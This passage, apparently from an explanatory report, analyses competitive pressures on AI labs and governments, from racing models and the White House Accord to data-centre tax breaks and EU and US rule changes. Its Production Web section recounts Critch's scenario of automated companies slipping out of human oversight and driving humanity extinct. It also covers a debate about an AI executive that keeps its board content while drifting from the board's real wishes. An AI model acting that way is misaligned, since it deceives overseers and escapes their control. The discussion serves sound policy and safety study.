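where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, just as the firms in the layoff model counted only a fifth of the sales they destroyed. The second term is what a lab gains by taking the prize from the others. If all three speed up equally, their chances of winning don't change.

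| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | differs between labs | 57% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

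When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, because they are still competing with each other for the prize. A lab that gives up almost all of its research achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. If it instead limits research to 5% or 10% of its computing power, it achieves 28% or 30%. A pledge by all three labs to slow down would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

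Some of the figures in the table are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research. The 69 months is a result, but it comes from a rule that almost halts capability research. The labs still finish because their total computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes enough.

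These results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If a race at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%, and a racing lab demands about 7 times as much safety for a month's delay as the labs would if they acted together, instead of 33 times as much. If the chance from a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, no value of κ would make labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that these estimates are not conditional on a race at full speed and so should be lower than the figure in the model.

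### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

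In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could still lower the risk if the audits led to more safety work. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4%.

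The size of this response depends on Gan's simplifying choice to leave revenue from customers during the takeoff out of the labs' payoffs. Labs in the model therefore accept that research and safety would take up all of their computing power, leaving none for customers. Real labs need that revenue and would probably speed up less. Gan also does not model how well the audits would work, which outsiders may find hard to judge because the accord does not require the companies to publish the results. The accord allows for turning the controls into law later, which would make them binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

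A speed limit would be harder to enforce than an audit requirement. The same chips train new models and serve customers, so a regulator would have to see what each lab was using them for. A lab that secretly cheated would also improve its chance of winning. If the labs agreed on a limit among themselves, they might violate competition law.

Gan finds one alternative that needs no limit on research. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow down as much as under the common rule. In practice, labs could delay publication or keep their best work private. Foreign labs, which the model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

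## Why competing governments might fail to regulate

A common rule binds only companies within a government's jurisdiction. Gan's model leaves out foreign labs, and the four companies in the earlier example all answer to one regulator. If those companies could move abroad or foreign rivals could replace them, the regulator might decide not to write the rule. People who see proxy harms as a trap expect most governments to reason this way.

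### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch's 2021 essay, makes the argument through a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade with one another until they can operate without anyone else. They sell people many goods at very low prices, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

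Critch tells several versions, and governments fail in each. In the first, the companies switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. In version 1c, banks automate as well, so the trail survives. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. The rules fail anyway:

1. Some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies.
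2. Those countries' economies boom. GDP and export revenue rise, and citizens get more goods and services.
3. Countries with stricter rules loosen them too, or lose significance.
4. Some people ask officials to shut the companies down, but governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Lawsuits don't help either, because it is hard to persuade a court that companies selling so much so cheaply are doing harm.

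Critch varies who does what between versions to show that the ending stays the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI company may achieve little while competition still rewards faster production. A government that kept strict rules on its own would be like the distracted walker.

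Readers can examine the story's first three steps without believing its ending, though the story is not evidence that any of this will happen. Those steps depend on the assumptions that strict rules greatly reduce a country's output, that companies can move to laxer countries or lose out to rivals there, and that governments mind falling behind more than the harm. Critch himself mentions research on regulatory races that went to the top or the middle instead of the bottom.

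### Competing for firms

The governments in version 1c compete for firms, for economic and military power, and for the approval of citizens who enjoy cheap goods. These pressures need different remedies, so it helps to consider the competition for firms separately first.

Suppose two countries each host one industry. Under lax rules, an industry is worth 10 to its host in profits, wages and taxes, and causes 12 in harm, half of it in each country. Under strict rules, it is worth 4 to its host and causes no harm. If only one country is strict, its industry moves to the other and operates there under lax rules. The table shows what one country gets in each case.

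| | Other country is strict | Other country is lax |
|---|---|---|
| This country is strict | 4 | −12 |
| This country is lax | 8 | −2 |

When both countries are lax, each gets 10 from its own industry and suffers 6 of harm from each industry, for a net of −2. When only one is lax, it hosts both industries and gets 20 − 12 = 8, while the strict country has no industry and still suffers 12 of harm. Laxity is therefore the dominant strategy. It leaves a country 4 better off if the other is strict and 10 better off if the other is lax. Yet both countries would prefer the 4 each would get if both were strict, which puts them in the same position as Alexander's fish farmers.

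This result requires both that industries can move and that harm crosses the border. If industries couldn't move, a strict country would get 4 from its own industry and a lax one 10 − 6 = 4, minus any harm from abroad in both cases, so the government would have no reason to prefer laxity. Suppose instead that industries can move but all the harm stays where they operate, like noise from a factory. If the other country were strict, a lax country would attract both industries and get 20 − 24 = −4, while a strict one would get 4. If the other country were lax, being strict would give 0 and being lax −2. Strictness is better in both cases, because a government gains nothing by attracting an industry that does more damage at home than it is worth.

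### Rules that follow the user

The rule in the table is origin-based, meaning it applies where the industry operates. An origin-based rule is a poor way to control a feed because the company can move its headquarters and keep serving the same users. A destination-based rule applies where the users are, so the company can't avoid it by moving.

Now suppose the numbers describe each country's own users. Serving them under lax rules is worth 10 to their country but causes 12 of harm, all of it in that country. Serving them under strict rules is worth 4 and causes no harm. A country therefore nets 4 with strict rules and −2 with lax ones, whatever the other country does. Strict rules are now the dominant strategy, and the two governments don't need an agreement to adopt them.

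The other government might retaliate on behalf of its companies, for instance with tariffs. Strictness is still the better choice if the country would lose less than 6 to retaliation. A government that sees a 50% chance of losing 10 expects to lose 5, so it should still be strict. The companies might also threaten to leave. If they all left and nobody replaced them, the country would get 0, which is better than the −2 from laxity. But if the harm were 8 instead of 12, laxity would be worth 2, and a believable threat to leave would be enough to stop the rule.

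Who receives the 10 also matters. If the company is foreign, much of its profit goes abroad, so a strict rule costs the regulating country less and the company's home country more. This makes the rule more attractive to the regulating country, but it also makes retaliation more likely.

Feeds and companion chatbots mostly fit the destination-based version, since most of the people they harm live in the same country as the users. The government needs some leverage over the company, and it has some when the company could lose advertising or subscription revenue in that country. A chatbot that people download from an anonymous developer and run on their own computers would be much harder to regulate.

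A data centre that raises its neighbours' water and electricity bills is closer to the noisy factory. It can choose among many sites, but the damage falls on whichever town hosts it, so a town has reason to refuse a bad deal even if the next town would accept it.

The layoff model is closer to the original table. A country that taxed automation would raise its own firms' costs, and foreign competitors could take their sales. The border charge that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest would make the tax destination-based, at least for goods sold at home. A catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system fits the original table best. It could kill people in countries that had banned the system, and no rule those countries set for their own users would protect them.

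### Competing for power and for votes

A destination-based rule helps less when governments care about being stronger than their rivals. Suppose all the harm still falls at home, but each government counts every point of its industry's lead over the other's as worth 2 points, because it expects to turn the lead into influence or weapons. A country that is strict alone has an industry worth 4 against its rival's 10. It counts the gap of 6 as a loss of 12, so its payoff falls from 4 to −8, while the lax country's payoff rises from −2 to 10. Laxity is again the dominant strategy, even though no company has moved. If both countries are lax, neither leads, and each gets −2.

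This describes a race to build the most capable AI models better than it describes feeds. Slowing a lab's research may well reduce a country's military capability. Making a feed stop at midnight could do so only indirectly, by reducing the advertising revenue that pays for some companies' AI research.

Competition for votes within a country can block a rule even without a foreign rival. Suppose voters enjoy the full benefit of 10 from a feed under lax rules but notice only 3 of the 12 in harm. Lax rules then seem to them to be worth 7 and strict rules 4, so a party that promises strict rules loses. An international agreement would not change what voters notice, but better evidence about the harm might. Competition for votes can also favour strict rules, as it may when parents worry about what their children see.

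### When regulatory competition is efficient

A government may have good reason to relax a rule to attract firms. A poor region, for example, may accept more smoke than a rich one in return for jobs. Swire defines a race to the bottom more narrowly, as states lowering their environmental standards "to suboptimal levels" to attract industry.

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) describes conditions under which competition leads to the right standards. In its model, communities compete for capital, which raises local wages. Each community votes on a tax on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. Suppose allowing one more tonne of smoke would attract enough capital to raise a town's total wages by $40, but residents would pay $50 to avoid the smoke. They vote no, which is also the right decision for the country, because the same people would get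 the extra wages and breathe the smoke. Every community in the model tightens its standard until slightly cleaner air would cost as much in wages as residents are willing to pay for it. It taxes capital only enough to cover the services that capital uses, such as police and fire protection.

The result changes if communities tax capital more heavily than that. Suppose the new capital would also bring the town $20 in tax. The town would then gain $60 and accept the smoke. But if the capital would otherwise have gone to another town, that town loses the $20, and the country as a whole is $10 worse off. This exception is important because most governments tax companies to pay for other things. Oates had warned in 1972 that competition over taxes could leave local governments providing too few services.

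Oates and Schwab also find distortions when a community's residents have different interests. For example, a wage-earning majority might vote to allow more smoke than is good for the town as a whole, including the pensioners who breathe it. A country with a large technology industry could make the same mistake about feeds if the people who earn a living from them outvoted the people they harm.

Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, uses the model to attack a standard argument for national environmental rules in the United States, as he first did in 1992. States that compete for industry are selling the right to locate there, and competition between sellers is usually good. Revesz starts from a presumption that states should decide for themselves, since their citizens want different things and face different costs. Countries may also reasonably disagree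 about how much screen time is too much.

Revesz grants several exceptions. A firm with market power can obtain a standard that is too lax, while a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. If large producers have lower costs than small ones, competition between states can push standards in either direction. National minimum standards would then be right in some cases and national maximum standards in others.

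AI has several of these features. Training a leading model costs far more than serving one extra user, and only a few companies can afford to do it. But the United States, China and the European Union also have market power, because large companies don't want to lose that many users. The theory therefore does not predict a general race to the bottom. A small country that hopes to host an AI company may have to accept the company's terms. A government that wants to protect users in a large market is in a much stronger position.

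Revesz's chapter *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* calls the case for a central government stepping in "analytically unimpeachable" when pollution crosses borders and states can't bargain with each other. It also shows how local targets can make the problem worse. The Clean Air Act set standards for the air inside each state, so a state could meet them by encouraging tall smokestacks, which sent the pollution to its neighbours. In 1970 the United States had two stacks over 500 feet high, and by 1985 it had more than 180.

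Destination-based rules could have a similar side effect. A government that protects its own users has little reason to care what its companies do to users elsewhere. Companies might keep their most aggressive designs for countries that have no rules.

Revesz also objects that, under common standards, governments barred from competing over one rule will compete over others. Countries that agreed on limits for feeds might instead offer technology companies lower taxes or weaker labour laws. That would reduce the agreement's benefit but not necessarily cancel it, since a tax cut may do less damage than a harmful product.

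### Arbitrage and capture

In the two-country game, companies obey whatever rule applies to them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give them more choices in *AI regulation* (2025). After a government makes a rule, companies can comply with it or evade it. If they evade it, the government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to any company whose products affect its citizens, wherever the company is. Companies can then comply or leave the market.

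Enforcement takes money and political effort, which reduce the same margin of 6 that retaliation does. If enforcement lowers a strict country's payoff by 3, the country is left with 1 instead of 4. This is still better than −2, but retaliation that lowers the payoff by just over 3 would now make strictness unattractive.

Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation when countries regulate separately. If countries tolerate differences in their rules, companies can exploit the gaps. If every country insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Companies sometimes avoid this by following the strictest rule everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. For instance, Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues doubted in 2025 that European AI rules would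 spread this way. They expected countries to act independently on matters they considered strategic, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where it benefited them.

Companies should find it easier to comply with different national rules on feeds than on model training. A company can use the same app everywhere and switch off autoplay for users in one country, while a rule about training data may require a different model. A government that regulates feeds therefore depends less on other governments copying it, but it also can't count on its rule spreading.

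Lancieri and colleagues also discuss regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. They say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law. They think the French AI company Mistral partly did the same with European AI policy.

A captured government can look just like a trapped one from outside, since both keep their rules lax and may blame foreign competition. One way to tell them apart is to offer an agreement that would also bind their rivals. A trapped government should welcome it, since its payoff would rise from −2 to 4. A captured government would look for another reason to refuse, because the companies it serves would earn less under strict rules even if their foreign rivals faced the same ones.

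### Governments that misjudge the race

Governments can also misjudge what they would lose by regulating AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules until it has won the AI race and restore them afterwards. Abiri disputes all three assumptions this belief depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that arriving first adds more to a country's security than the missing safeguards take away.

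Abiri's evidence that leads don't last comes mainly from comparisons of American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing methods, openly released models and researchers who change jobs.

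These figures stop in February 2025, so they don't show how large the gap is now. On some of the other tests he cites, the gap may have narrowed because both models were close to a perfect score. A short lead could still matter. In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 18 months, so a few months could decide who wins the prize. Abiri accepts that a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage, but he doubts it would.

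The evidence on how much rules slow companies down is mixed. Abiri points out that the American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that gave it more resources and fixed deadlines. In Britain, firms that tested financial products under supervision raised 15% more funding. But the drug figures compare fast reviews with slow ones, while the companies object to having any review. Abiri also notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This shows, as he argues, that China is not the lawless competitor American companies describe, but it also suggests that a safety check can take about as long as the leads he considers too brief to matter.

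On security, Abiri argues that a country racing to build AI without safeguards develops dangerous capabilities that its adversaries will soon have too. He expects more disinformation and cyberattacks at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

In the game about power, each government valued a one-point lead at 2 points. If the lead lasts only a quarter as long as they expect, it may be worth only half a point. A country that is strict alone then gets 4 − 3 = 1, and a country that is lax alone gets −2 + 3 = 1. Being strict is therefore 3 points better, whatever the other country does. Much of the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* implies that governments are making a mistake of this kind, although its title suggests a trap. A mistaken government would gain by keeping its safeguards even if its rivals dropped theirs, whereas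 a trapped one needs an agreement with them.

Mistaken governments may be just as hard to persuade, because some people benefit from the mistake. Abiri thinks the race argument persists because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. He documents American senators, the vice president and most of the leading AI companies using it, and Chinese leaders speaking in similar terms. Companies have also used it for products with little connection to military power. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

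### Bargaining and the cost of restraint

Everyone dies in the Production Web scenario, including the companies' shareholders, so every company would gain from an agreement to slow down. In the comments on Critch's essay, Paul Christiano asked why well-aligned AI systems would not arrange one. He argued that an AI chief executive that did what its shareholders wanted would warn the board about where things were heading and spend the company's wealth on things shareholders cared about instead of on ever more production. If it didn't, he argued, it was badly misaligned, and the scenario was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

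Critch replied that the trouble would begin with the boards. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first, even after it warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano answered that a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants.

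This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means, but it affects what people should work on. Christiano would concentrate on building systems that don't drift. Critch thought that companies already had strong reasons to build such systems, and that an extra researcher would achieve more by studying how companies and countries could bargain.

Christiano's argument offers less reassurance about the harms that feeds cause now. The shareholders in Critch's scenario have a reason to bargain because they will die too. But a ranking model can do exactly what its company wants and still harm people who own no shares in the company, in which case the company has nothing to gain by negotiating. Shareholders can be harmed too, because the share price is only a proxy for their interests. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders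 live.

The two also disagreed about how much restraint costs. Christiano imagined a world in which people invest 99% of their income on average while he invests 95% and spends the rest on other things he values. He reckoned that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, his share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income invested, his share would be multiplied by

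10,000^(−0.04/0.99) ≈ 0.69

which is a fall of less than a third. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of so rich a world's income, so Christiano thought this kind of competition far too slow to squeeze out human values.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny but worried about the early stages. Suppose a group in one country cares only about efficient production. It gains ground in steps too small to alarm anyone, and its country begins to outgrow a rival, which copies the group's methods to keep up. Eventually, people who care about anything else lose control in both countries. Christiano asked why such a group would grow faster than people who cared about human welfare and also invested heavily. Critch didn't give an example that satisfied him and planned to return to the question in another post.

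Carl Shulman, who also took part, thought that governments would step in. A few powers, chiefly China and the United States with its allies, produce much of the world's output. Because there are so few of them, they could bargain with each other, and they are strong enough to make smaller countries close any havens for unregulated AI. He expected them to make large sacrifices to avoid extinction, much as they have avoided nuclear war, although he conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI control this century.

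Shulman's reasoning depends on how bad the harm is. No government will threaten another over teenagers' lost sleep. But a government can deal with lost sleep by making rules for users in its own country, so it needs an agreement with other governments much less.

Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Moloch Hasn't Won* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because perfect competition is rare. Under perfect competition, a seller whose costs are slightly higher than everyone else's goes out of business. Governments face less pressure because they have few close rivals and most of their citizens never leave. Countries with very different taxes and labour laws have coexisted for decades. A strict country in version 1c might therefore lose some significance but stay strict.

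The two-country game overstates the pressure to be lax because in it a strict country loses its whole industry. If only a tenth of the industry leaves and the rest complies, laxity is still the dominant strategy, but its advantage shrinks from 4 to 0.4 when the other country is strict and from 10 to 1 when the other country is lax. A government might well give up that much to satisfy worried parents.

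## Whether governments have in fact held back

Governments have regulated and taxed mobile industries for long enough to provide some evidence of how much industry a strict country loses. If governments are trapped, we would expect strict places to lose activity to lax ones, and governments to weaken their rules and give rivals as the reason. We would also expect strict places to copy the rules of lax ones, as they do in Critch's Production Web.

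### How much activity strict places lose

Most research on the first prediction concerns pollution, where economists distinguish two claims. The weaker claim, the pollution haven effect, is that a country that tightens its rules will export fewer polluting goods or import more of them. The stronger claim, the pollution haven hypothesis, is that lax rules matter more than wages, roads and nearby customers, so freer trade moves dirty industry to countries with lax rules.

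The evidence for the modest claim is better. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that in American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986, net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But for the average industry, the rise they attributed to those costs was only about a tenth of the total growth in trade. *Do Environmental Policies affect Global Value Chains* (2016), an OECD study of trade between richer and large emerging economies in the 1990s and 2000s, found that stricter policies had no significant effect on a country's overall trade in manufactured goods, but some effect on which goods it specialised in. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead firms to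 invent cleaner technology.

Michael Greenstone found larger effects within the United States in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (2002). The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on counties with dirty air. Over 15 years, those counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, compared with counties under looser rules. Some of this activity probably moved to the counties with looser rules, so the country as a whole lost less.

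A factory that moves to the next county keeps its customers, suppliers and currency, but one that moves abroad may lose all three. Lax rules should therefore attract more business from a neighbouring state than from another country.

These studies may understate the effect of a severe rule. Governments rarely adopt a rule that they expect to drive out a large employer, and they often exempt the industries most able to leave. Pollution control is also a small part of most manufacturers' costs. The research shows that the rules governments have adopted caused little relocation abroad, but we can't infer from it how many companies would leave a country that banned their main source of profit.

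Taxes on company profits fit the prediction better. The average headline rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. They found that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point on average, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. They attributed most of the fall in these countries' rates to the removal of controls on moving capital abroad.

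A response of 0.7 makes cuts larger but doesn't drive rates to zero. Suppose every country has some reason of its own to cut its rate by one point. Each then also responds to the others' cuts, so the total cut *x* satisfies

*x* = 1 + 0.7*x*

which gives *x* = 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points. Competition more than triples the original cut, and then the process stops. Revenue has held up better than rates. Rich countries collected a larger share of GDP from corporate taxes in the early 2020s than in 1980, partly because governments removed deductions as they cut rates and partly because profits grew.

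Most of these taxes are origin-based, so a company can lower its bill by moving profits or factories to another country. (More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15%.) The long decline is therefore a reason for caution about taxing AI companies where they are based, but much less so about taxing advertising shown to a country's own residents.

### The subsidy race for data centres

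A data centre that does more harm than good is not worth attracting, like the noisy factory in the two-country game. But towns and states can still compete for worthwhile data centres by waiving their taxes. Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that this competition was still fierce in January 2026.

Forty American states subsidise data centres, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours repeal. Ten states each lose over $100 million a year, and Texas and Virginia over $1 billion each. At least 14 states do not disclose the cost.

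Pennsylvania's tax break for data centres began in 2017 as a refund that cost at most $5 million a year. In 2021 the state switched to an exemption that officials expect to cost nearly $1.9 billion over seven years, according to WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (2026). Ohio expected its tax break to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion, according to 560 The Answer's *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. Some of this growth was unintended. Many states approved their exemptions when data centres were a small part of the economy, well before ChatGPT set off the construction boom, according to Fortune (2026).

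So far this looks like a race to the bottom, but many states began to pull out in 2026. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to restrict or repeal the subsidies. Bills passed in eight states and failed in 17, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' subsidies. Arizona suspended its exemption until June 2029, and the governor of Texas wants to repeal the Texas exemption in 2027, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. New York's governor imposed a one-year halt on the construction of data centres that use 50 megawatts or more (Leddy, 2026, *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*). Washington's governor has proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centres, but the legislature still has to approve this (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose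 Out on Tax Breaks*).

Other states have kept their subsidies or added new ones. In Virginia, which has the world's largest data centre market, the Senate wanted to end the tax exemption in January 2027, while the House wanted to keep it with new environmental conditions. The governor urged caution because companies rely on the exemption when they decide to invest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that the state eventually taxed data centres' electricity but kept the exemption. Both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature passed versions of a repeal, but neither version reached the governor, according to Truthout's *A Lucrative Tax Break Is Fueling Pennsylvania’s Amazon Data Center Boom*. Kentucky created an exemption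 in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

Events in Indiana suggest some governments were mistaken rather than trapped. In 2024, economic development officials told the St. Joseph County council that Amazon would abandon an $11 billion project unless it got tax breaks. The council approved the breaks, which cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026 alone. Randy Figg, who voted for them, now thinks Amazon would probably have come anyway. In October 2026, the city of Kokomo announced that Digital Realty planned a large campus there without local tax breaks. The city expects the company to pay $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the campus is complete in 2033. Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (2026) reports both cases and quotes the economist Justin Ross, who says many local officials did not understand how much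 bargaining power they had.

Suppose a site is worth $60 million a year more to a company than the next-best one. A council that knows this can charge almost $60 million a year in tax, but one that thinks the company would do just as well elsewhere will charge nothing and believe that competition left it no choice. The company has an incentive to encourage this belief, which the council can't check.

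Kokomo's success doesn't prove that subsidies never mattered. By then, 36 of Indiana's 92 counties had banned data centres or put new ones on hold, which left companies with fewer sites to choose from. Each refusal strengthened the other councils' bargaining position, even without an agreement between them. The boom in demand for AI also made companies impatient to build. Councils may start offering tax breaks again if demand falls.

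Voters also influence governments. Koklanaris (2026), in *Md. Governor Calls For Ending Data Centers' Tax Exemption*, writes that governors increasingly backed away from the tax breaks as the November elections approached. Residents had noticed their electricity bills. This is a more favourable case for regulation than lost sleep or lost trust, which do not appear on a monthly bill.

Ohio's business groups warned that pausing the exemption would send investment to other states. Researchers can check this by tracking whether projects planned for Ohio move to neighbouring Kentucky. If they do, the exemption mattered. This would be much better evidence than the warnings, although the comparison is imperfect because Kentucky charges data centres a 6% sales tax on energy, plus up to 3% more for schools, and Ohio charges neither.

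### Four reasons to weaken a rule

The second prediction is harder to test, because a government may cite foreign rivals whatever its real reason. Each possible reason should leave different evidence behind:

| Reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A race among equals | The government relaxes the rules that most affect its competitive position, and would accept a limit that also bound its rivals |
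| Lobbying | The changes match what particular companies asked for, including some that do nothing for the country's position |
| Doubts about the rule | The government changes the parts that officials can't apply well, and keeps or strengthens the rest |
| Coercion by a stronger state | The change follows a threat, and countries less exposed to that threat keep similar rules |

A government can have more than one reason for the same decision, but it matters which reasons apply because they have different remedies. An agreement with rivals helps a government that is racing against them, but it does little for one that has written an unworkable rule.

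### Europe's postponement

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A company that trains a hiring model to find people who resemble its past employees is using a proxy, and the duties would require it to manage the risks. The duties were due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but a week before the deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

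The postponement fits the trap in some ways. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that its supporters talked about protecting Europe's competitiveness. The law was also one of ten packages to simplify EU rules that the Commission has proposed since February 2025, after a call from national leaders, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the other packages cover subjects such as agriculture, chemicals and food safety. European leaders evidently wanted less regulation in general, not only where they feared losing an AI race.

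The law's own explanation is that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This would be a convenient excuse for a government that wanted to deregulate. But other parts of the law support it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes several:

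- The duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers.
- The Omnibus banned AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026.
- The European AI Office gained powers to carry out inspections, demand information and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. It alone now supervises certain AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms.

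A government relaxing its rules to catch up with America and China would probably have started with general-purpose models. American pressure does not explain the pattern well either. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. American companies make most of the leading general-purpose models, yet Europe kept its rules for those models.

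Lobbying is harder to rule out, since many kinds of company use high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. To assess its influence, we would need to compare the changes with what companies requested in private meetings and written submissions. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus has only postponed this problem. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

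A delay can also have permanent effects. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system on the market before the new date will be covered by the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring model that a company sells in 2027 and never significantly redesigns will therefore be exempt from duties that the original timetable would have imposed.

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards arrive and the duties start in December 2027, the official explanation will be credible. A second postponement after the standards were finished would be much stronger evidence than the first that Europe is holding back for competitive reasons.

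### Washington and the American states

In the United States, national politicians have cited China most openly as a reason not to regulate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters argued that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Opponents of state rules have since tried several other ways to override, or "preempt", them:

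| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money |
| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law, while suits from the Justice Department and xAI were pending |
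| June 2026 | A Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI, combined with national audits |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's |
| November 2026 | The Democratic sponsor proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the national one |

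By early December, none of the attempts to override state law had become a statute. This outline of the conflict comes mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

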